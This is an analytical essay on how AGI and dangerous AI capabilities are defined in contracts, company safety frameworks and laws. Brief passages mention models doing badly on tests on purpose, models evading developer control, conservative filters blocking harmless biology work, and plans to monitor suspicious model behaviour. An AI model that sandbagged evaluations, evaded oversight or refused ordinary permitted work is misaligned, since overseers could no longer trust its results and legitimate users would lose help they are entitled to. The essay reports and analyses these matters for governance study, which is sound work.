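The Charter uses the word "systems", while the contract uses "a system". Suppose OpenAI had one model that outperformed programmers, another that outperformed accountants, and so on through most paid work. Together they might satisfy the Charter, but none would satisfy the contract on its own. A similar question about whether to assess models together or separately came up in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. An internal model produced the proof, and the company used a weaker model, GPT-6 Astra, to formalise and check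 it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) warns against crediting one system with what several have done.

In the terms introduced earlier, this definition has a concept and the beginnings of a criterion, but no test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) lists what the definition leaves open: which occupations count, how good the work must be, how much supervision is allowed, and at what cost and speed. Small differences in economic wording can shift forecasts by decades. In expert surveys the paper cites, the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. In the same literature, the full automation of labour does not reach even odds until 2116.

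At first, OpenAI alone seems to have had the power to decide whether it had reached AGI. In 2025 the company wrote that an outside panel would "now" verify its declaration, which implies that a declaration had previously been enough. Microsoft therefore had good reason to want a test that required more than OpenAI's own announcement.

### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement defined AGI by profit. According to the report, which Willison quotes, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits that its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. Under this test, Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could afford to pay everything Microsoft was due.

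Court documents later showed how Microsoft had calculated its own share. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that planning papers from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on an investment of about $13 billion. According to California Insider, the target was to rise with inflation, and from 2025 by a further 20 per cent a year until OpenAI met it. Four of those annual increases would bring it to about $191 billion, even without inflation. If the AGI test depended on how much investors could claim, as the reported wording suggests, the threshold would have risen for reasons unrelated to AI.

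A profit test has advantages in a contract. Accountants know how to measure profit, and courts are used to disputes about it. Microsoft and OpenAI would not have had to agree on what intelligence is. A developer would also find it harder to fake $100 billion of profit in audited accounts than to train a model to do well on a benchmark.

The reported wording had less of that advantage because it depended on whether OpenAI's systems had the *ability* to generate the profits. An auditor can check profits a company has already made, but that ability has to be forecast. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder, but it could have argued before then that it had passed the test.

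Profit is also a poor measure of general intelligence. A company might earn $100 billion by selling advertisements around a mediocre chatbot. Another might build a system that outperformed people at most work but earn very little because competitors had built similar systems and driven prices down. Aguilera Briones raises a related objection to economic definitions in general, arguing that a machine can replace a worker because it is cheap, without matching human thinking.

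How much this matters depends on which account of the agreement is right. The Decoder describes the profit figure as an addition to the Charter's wording. If so, the lucrative chatbot would not have counted as AGI, and the profit condition could only have delayed a finding that AGI had been reached. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* treats profit as the whole definition, which could have counted systems that were not AGI and excluded systems that were. Some accounts describe a separate profit test called "sufficient AGI". That label comes from press reports, and OpenAI's 2025 and 2026 public announcements about the partnership do not use it.

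Thurrott also thought the companies could have tied their partnership to profits and left AGI out of it. That seems right for a clause meant to protect an investor's return, because the term "AGI" doesn't help an accountant apply the clause and could lead the companies into a needless argument about intelligence.

### A panel without published criteria

Before OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their contract in 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, believed his company would soon be able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Futurism. Accounts also differed on what Microsoft would lose if OpenAI declared AGI. Futurism wrote that Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's future products, but a source had told The Information that Microsoft would get anything OpenAI developed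 by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI.

*The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) set out new terms on 28 October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an "independent expert panel" would have to verify the declaration. Verification would end revenue sharing between the companies and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though the research rights would expire in 2030 at the latest. Until AGI, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and remain the only cloud provider for OpenAI's programming interface. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include any that came after AGI.

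These terms made the verdict less important, since Microsoft could no longer suddenly lose the models themselves. OpenAI would still benefit from an early verdict, and Microsoft mostly from a late one. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, its models would be subject to compute thresholds well above what leading models then needed. The contract therefore combined a test that would need expert judgement with a proxy that anyone with the training records could check.

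OpenAI's announcement didn't name the panel's members, say who would choose them, or give the criteria they would use. None of this seems to have become public before the arrangement ended. As OpenAI described the process, the panel could confirm or reject a declaration but could not make one itself, so OpenAI controlled when the panel would consider the question. If the panel had received only the Charter's wording, it would have had to decide for itself which occupations counted and how much supervision would disqualify a system. The IAU's first panel on the definition of "planet" had deadlocked, even though far less money depended on its decision.

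On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced a large funding round from Amazon and others. The same day, OpenAI's *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. The companies still did not publish the definition.

### How the clause ended

Two months later Microsoft and OpenAI amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively. OpenAI could now serve its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of revenue, while OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap. Those payments would be "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

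The April announcement doesn't mention AGI or explicitly abolish the clause or the panel. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and noted that The Verge had concluded the same. The inference is sound for the payments, which now have a fixed end date, and for exclusivity, which Microsoft no longer has. It is weaker for the research methods, because Microsoft's rights to them had depended partly on the panel and the announcement doesn't mention those rights.

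Better evidence came in September 2026 from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. When reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra asked him whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, according to a report in The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

The table gives the terms at each stage, as far as they are public.

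| Stage | Who decided | Test | What followed from AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | Apparently OpenAI | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's licence covered only "pre-AGI" technology |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | Apparently OpenAI | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit, perhaps on top of the earlier wording | Microsoft would lose access to later technology, though perhaps only to what came after 2030 |
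| October 2025 | OpenAI declares, a panel verifies | Unpublished | Revenue sharing, exclusivity and research rights end; rights to models and products continue to 2032 |
| April 2026 | Nobody, it appears | None | Nothing announced; payments run to 2030 and the licence to 2032 |

In April, OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early by reaching AGI, and Microsoft gave up exclusive rights that might have lasted for years if AGI was slow to arrive. In return, neither company had to win a dispute over the definition of AGI.

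### Amazon's redacted milestone

Amazon's share of the February 2026 funding may have come with another AGI clause. Two days before the announcement, Sharma's Reuters article *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* relayed a report by The Information that Amazon would invest $15 billion at once and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or sold shares to the public. The terms were still under negotiation, and Reuters could not verify the report.

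Amazon's regulatory filings confirm the amounts and the trigger tied to a public share offering, according to GeekWire. They also describe a "Mandatory Funding Event" that would oblige Amazon to buy all its remaining shares within five business days, but Amazon redacted the event's definition. Amazon can choose to buy the shares sooner, and its obligation expires at the end of 2028.

When CNBC interviewed Altman about the deal, he said, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the hidden milestone is not AGI. Altman may have meant that, but he mentioned only deals in which AGI stops something, as it would have under the Microsoft agreement. The reported Amazon milestone would start a payment. The claim that the milestone is AGI therefore still depends on The Information's unnamed sources, who described a draft of the deal.

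### Why the court did not define AGI

The judge in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed his claims without ruling on what AGI means. Musk had sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024 for abandoning their commitment to remain a non-profit, and asked for $150 billion in damages. After three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that he had missed the three-year limit for suing. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the verdict was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed with it. On 18 May 2026 she dismissed the claims as untimely, along with a related claim against Microsoft. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

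Even a ruling on the merits might not have defined AGI. The court would have had to decide whether OpenAI's leaders had created a charitable trust through their dealings with Musk, whether they had breached it, and whether they had enriched themselves unjustly. None of those questions obviously depends on whether a particular model is generally intelligent. The exhibits were more useful, because they included the 2019 contract and the papers behind Microsoft's $92 billion target.

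### What researchers offer instead

Researchers have proposed several definitions that don't depend on profits. A team at Google DeepMind graded systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. A chess program can be superhuman in performance but narrow in range. The performance levels rise from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". The team graded autonomy on a separate scale. It rated the leading language models of the time "Emerging AGI", the lowest general level, and thought "Competent AGI" was closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

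A contract could name one of these levels, but the parties would still need a test. Aguilera Briones points out that the DeepMind team described the properties suitable benchmarks would need but did not supply a ready-to-run set.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult", and they do supply tests for it. They divide cognition into ten areas, following Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human mental abilities. They adapt tests that psychologists give to people, and each area counts for 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Both models had serious weaknesses, particularly in storing long-term memories.

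Two models with the same total across the ten areas can have very different abilities. A model with full marks in nine areas and none in the tenth would score 90 per cent, and so would a model with 90 per cent in every area. If the missing ability were long-term memory, the first model would be a poor substitute for a well-educated adult. It is also uncertain whether a test built for people measures the same ability in a machine. A person who can recite a long list of numbers has a good memory, but a language model may be able to do so only because the list is in its input.

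François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, thinks measuring performance is a mistake. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires a skill it was not prepared for. On this view, a system that does a task perfectly after practising on a million examples may show less intelligence than one that does it fairly well after three. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorising. In 2025 the best competition entry solved 24 per cent of a private set. Critics reply that a system could become very good at this sort of puzzle without becoming generally intelligent.

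Other researchers refuse to set a single threshold for AGI. They argue that people disagree about it because they value different abilities and want different futures, so more data on models won't resolve the disagreement. They may well be right, but two companies can't base a contract on this view, and a researcher who holds it would presumably advise them to leave the term out.

### One claim, several verdicts

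Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against each kind of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Aguilera Briones composed the claim from arguments common between 2023 and 2025.

| Definition | What it counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Better than people at chosen tasks | Task results | Can pass, if one accepts the choice of tasks |
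| OpenAI's Charter | Economically valuable work | Undecided without evidence that AI can replace most labour |
| DeepMind's levels | Performance and breadth | "Emerging AGI", so not yet competent |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten areas of cognition | Fails, because of gaps such as memory |
| Chollet | Efficiency at learning new skills | Fails, on the 2025 puzzle scores |
| No single line | Nothing | No verdict |

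The claim gets much of its appeal from the phrase "well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase, but they require a system to match such an adult across all ten areas. The claim requires only that the system beat one at many tasks, and the person making the claim can choose which tasks. A defender can answer that a system able to do most of what educated people do for a living shouldn't fail because its memory works differently. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has force, but treats it as an argument for choosing one definition over another, a choice that more test results could not settle.

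Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, grouped them, wrote the claim and gave the verdicts, and says that independent evaluators still need to test the method. Without a second rater, there is no kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, for any of these judgements. Aguilera Briones found the same split after grouping the definitions differently, but this was likely because both groupings separated results on tasks from the underlying ability.

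Hendrycks and colleagues' scores alone support the modest conclusion that a model can outperform most adults on many tests of knowledge and still fall well short of their definition of artificial general intelligence. This reasoning applies to a definition meant to settle public disputes, but thresholds for dangerous capabilities are meant to trigger safety precautions, so someone setting one might reasonably accept more false alarms.

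### A real claim of arrival

In September 2026, Brockman ended his briefing on GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, compared the announcement with the Charter's standard of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI has a benchmark for such work, GDPval, but left it out of the launch materials, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* found odd. A good GDPval score would have been more relevant than most of the results OpenAI published, though it would not have proved the claim, since no one has set a pass mark.

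By then, the low puzzle scores behind one of Aguilera Briones's verdicts were out of date. ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark in the series Chollet began, puts a system in an unfamiliar interactive environment where it must work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard testing software and 99.9 per cent with software that kept its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. A contract with a pass mark of 90 per cent would therefore also have had to specify the software. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, cautions that even a near-perfect score would not by itself prove AGI.

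The psychologist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed testing AI on ten very different tasks and treating success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Brockman did not use that rule or any other. In the New Stack report that Siegler quotes, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He also said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to judge whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Six months earlier, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the expert panel.

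## How do companies and laws define dangerous AI capability?

Microsoft and OpenAI could end their dispute over AGI by removing the term from their contract. A developer that has just trained a powerful model can't avoid the question of danger this way, because it has to decide whether to release the model and with what restrictions. The leading developers make this decision under safety frameworks, which are published rules that name capability thresholds and describe what the company will do when a model reaches them. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been at version 3.4 since July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April, and the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025.

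### Three sets of thresholds

The table paraphrases the main thresholds. The Google DeepMind column follows version 3.0, from September 2025. Version 3.1 merged the risks of AI research with those of misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its developers did not intend.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain a catastrophic weapon and use it. Higher: replaces the rare experts needed to develop a novel one | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the work without people | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
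| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does this against many well-defended critical systems without people | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers and engineers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automates AI research | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or could do the work of any AI research team at Google at similar cost |

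Most of these criteria depend on a word such as "significantly", "meaningful" or "severe", which none of the companies defines numerically. The companies are more exact about the baseline for comparison. OpenAI considers how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's higher weapons threshold gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. Without a fixed date, a company could compare each model with the one before it, find little extra danger every time, and never reach the threshold.

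OpenAI tracks a capability and sets thresholds for it only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Requiring the risk to be measurable makes the framework easier to apply, but it would exclude a serious danger that nobody knows how to measure.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the company still restricts its models in this area. In November it released its newest model under two names, Fable and Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions.

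The companies are vaguer about their tests than about their criteria. Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI combines automated tests with slower studies by experts. Google DeepMind (2025) starts with early-warning evaluations and then makes a broader assessment. None of these approaches is a fixed procedure like the bedside examination for brain death. Evaluators can therefore switch to better tests as they appear, but an outsider can't repeat the test to check the verdict.

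At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, make the final decision. The board must also approve it if the company's case relies heavily on arguing that competitors' models pose similar risks. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that an internal body at Google DeepMind must approve a written safety case before the company releases a model broadly. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Outside evaluators now review some of these decisions, but at all three companies the people who decide work for the developer.

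The safeguards differ by threshold. At Anthropic's lower weapons threshold, they include automated filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating in biology or cybersecurity requires security controls, and also safeguards against misuse if OpenAI releases the model outside the company. OpenAI had not yet worked out what a Critical rating would require.

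Anthropic separates its own plans from the measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and says it "cannot commit" to adopting those measures unilaterally. For automated AI research, they include controls strong enough to stop even the developer's chief executive from misusing a model. Reaching the automated research threshold therefore changes Anthropic's stated plans more than its binding obligations.

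### How Anthropic met its research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is one of the more precise, and in November 2026 the company said it had reached that threshold. Under its policy, the threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

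For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI. The rate of improvement must also be twice the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

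Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient. Together, these have the effect of a ninefold increase in computing power. Two such years would give an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so doubling the rate means achieving that in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough to achieve this.

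The two comparisons can give different answers. If progress would have slowed to half its earlier speed without AI tools, and the tools kept it steady instead, AI would have doubled the rate Anthropic otherwise expected. But progress would be no faster than before, so Anthropic would not count this as meeting the threshold, which is meant to detect the start of AI rapidly improving itself.

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The company concluded that it had not met the threshold and rated the risk from automated research as low, though with less confidence than before. According to a summary on Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic's most concrete tests were beginning to "saturate", meaning they no longer registered improvements in its models. METR, a non-profit evaluator that saw the unredacted report, calculated that the private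 figures implied a factor of 1.97, but the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish that from 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

Anthropic revised its position over the next few months in documents for investors. In a prospectus for a public share sale, filed on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added that this had already happened, and that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.

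Three days later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concluded from the public version of the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

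METR's estimate only approximates the measure in the policy. The policy concerns AI capabilities as a whole, and models may be improving more slowly on work with no clear measure of success. But AI may already have sped up some of the research in METR's comparison period. If so, the acceleration relative to a period without AI's help would be more than double.

On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card, a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. In the card, Anthropic stated that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a second amendment to the prospectus, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that both documents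 can be right, because the card covers only Mythos 5.2, while the filing also covers the company's forecasts for later models.

It makes sense to let expectations count, because by the time a benchmark shows that progress has sped up, the research behind the improvement is finished. A company that waits for the benchmark will add its safeguards late. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation. The filing doesn't identify the future models, state how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or give a date, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the redacted evidence.

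Under the policy, Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" system for this threshold. It would keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. The company also plans ambitious security research and more systematic tests of its models' behaviour. In the November filing, it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

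The policy's wording leaves unclear when Anthropic's duty to obtain an outside review begins. The duty applies to any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that the company concludes has crossed the research threshold. In November Anthropic had concluded that the company had met the threshold but that its newest model had not. Someone reading the policy literally could argue that the duty had not yet begun, while someone considering the rule's purpose would say that it had, because the company counted expectations in order to act early.

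### The biology threshold it did not cross

The same week, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher weapons threshold. It had reached the same verdict on the previous version, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, published in September, explains the two biology thresholds. That version met the lower threshold because it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It did not meet the higher threshold because it could not do the work of the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic held that judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for its predecessor.

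The policy uses the words "observe or expect" only for research, so an expectation would not have been enough for this threshold. The difference is defensible because a model that nobody has built can't help anyone make a weapon, and the company can test each new model before releasing it. Research, by contrast, speeds up inside the company, possibly faster than the company can assess it. But testing before release works only if the tests detect sudden improvements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's verdict on biology but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance.

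The criterion is also hard to test directly. A model meets it if a team with millions of dollars and several people with recent doctorates could use the model to develop a weapon that might do as much harm as COVID-19. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A direct test would require such a team to develop the weapon, so evaluators have to give models safer tasks and infer whether they meet the criterion, much as neurologists test some brain functions and infer the loss of the others.

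Crossing the threshold would also change Anthropic's own plans less than one might expect. The company would extend its existing protections to more kinds of requests and share information with policymakers about the most likely threats. It associates much stronger security with this level, but as a recommendation for the industry.

### Proof of danger or proof of safety

A company can wait to add safeguards until the evidence shows that a model is dangerous, or it can add them whenever the evidence fails to rule danger out. Anthropic took the second, more cautious approach with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not determined that the model had reached the lower weapons threshold, but it applied its stronger protections because it could not rule this out. In 2026 OpenAI similarly announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cybersecurity capabilities in a later model, after rating its earlier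 models High. Doctors who test for brain death use the opposite burden of proof, and treat the patient as alive until they have established every condition for death.

A made-up example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose 10 out of 100 models are dangerous. Tests correctly flag 5 of the 10 as dangerous, give unclear results for 4 and wrongly pass 1. Of the 90 harmless models, the tests pass 59, give unclear results for 30 and wrongly flag 1.

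| | Act when danger is shown | Act unless danger is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Models restricted | 6 | 40 |
| False alarms | 1 | 31 |
| Dangerous models missed | 5 | 1 |

The cautious rule catches four more dangerous models but also raises 30 more false alarms. It is worth using here if missing a dangerous model is more than 7.5 times as bad as restricting a harmless one. More generally, if a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, a company should restrict a model whenever the probability that it is dangerous is above 1/(*k* + 1). For a *k* of 20, that threshold is about 5 per cent, so a company that is 90 per cent sure a model is safe should still restrict it.

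Better tests would produce fewer unclear results, so the two rules would lead to the same decision more often. But the tests have recently become less informative as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. If that continues, a company that restricts every model it can't clear will end up restricting all its strongest models, and the threshold will no longer help it decide which of them to restrict.

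False alarms also happen after a model has been judged dangerous, when a filter blocks a harmless request. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in June that the company had set its filters conservatively, so that they sometimes redirected harmless requests to a weaker model. The filters, which covered certain topics, redirected requests in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but the share may be much higher among biologists doing ordinary work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85 per cent, while still blocking work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The company can therefore treat a model as dangerous and still disrupt legitimate users less by improving the filter.

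### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can at least test with people whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave some of them access to leading AI models, while the others could use only the internet. From June to August 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who had used AI.

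Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) of those with only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

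The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not let most novices do this work, but much weaker evidence that they gave no meaningful help. So few people finished that a trial of this size would usually fail to detect even a doubling of the success rate. The interval ranges from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling. The frameworks do not specify whether a 1.4-fold improvement would be "meaningful".

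A larger trial would give a narrower interval, but it would take longer and cost more. This trial was published in February 2026, about six months after the laboratory work ended, and by then companies had released stronger models. The participants also had little experience, while Anthropic's lower threshold includes people with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, who might use the same advice more effectively. A company deciding whether to release a model next month can't wait for a trial like this, so it must rely mostly on faster tests done outside a laboratory.

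### What the laws say

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Because this criterion is relative, a model that qualifies today might not qualify in three years, even though it could do the same damage.

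The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic). A developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, using criteria that include the number of parameters (the adjustable values a model learns in training), the quality or size of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. Developers of models in the category must evaluate them, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 is more specific about the dangers, and lists weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and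 harmful manipulation.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training and later fine-tuning. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Information that people could readily find elsewhere does not count.

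New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Amendments in 2026 replaced most of that wording with definitions close to California's, including the threshold of 10^26 operations.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk but not what a model must be able to do to pose one. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks that set out their own capability thresholds. The UDDA similarly left the tests for death to "accepted medical standards". But those standards need the support of a substantial part of the medical profession, whereas SB 53 lets each large developer set its own thresholds. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California,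 New York and the EU.

A company can also use one definition for its own policy and another for the law. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as those that threaten humanity's existence or destabilise global systems. An incident that killed 60 people would meet California's definition but fall far short of Anthropic's. Anthropic deals with its legal duties in separate documents.

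### Counting operations

Anyone who knows a model's size and how much text it was trained on can estimate its training compute. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction. Working out how to improve the parameters takes about twice as many operations again, so the total is about six operations per parameter per token:

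training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 400 billion parameters, about the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model that Meta released in 2024, would need 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold but only about a third of California's, which is 10^26. With the same amount of text, a model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach California's threshold. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the calculation should count only those. A model with a trillion parameters that used 50 billion at a time would need 4.5 × 10^24 operations for the same text, which is below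 both thresholds.

Compute is a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more of it are generally more capable, and because developers can estimate how much they will use before training starts. It is also harder to manipulate than a benchmark score, since a model can learn to do badly on a test but can't change how much compute was used to train it. A regulator can check the amount from training records without having to decide what counts as "meaningful help".

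Compute is a poor measure of danger in other respects. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so the models below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. A small model can learn from the answers of a large one. A specialised model trained on biological data might be dangerous even if it is no larger than a mediocre chatbot. Models can also solve harder problems when given more time for each answer, which uses computing power after training. And two copies of the same model have the same training compute even if one has strong safeguards and the other has none.

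A proxy more closely tied to ability would avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would agree not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. More efficient algorithms lower the loss, an improvement that a count of operations misses. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different abilities.

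These are serious faults in a definition of danger, but they matter less if compute only decides which models to examine. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold then has to do some testing and paperwork, but can still release it. A dangerous model below the threshold could still be missed. The EU can designate such a model individually. SB 53 provides no equivalent power, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the law even if tests show that it could help someone make a weapon.

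## How stable are expert definitions once they are adopted?

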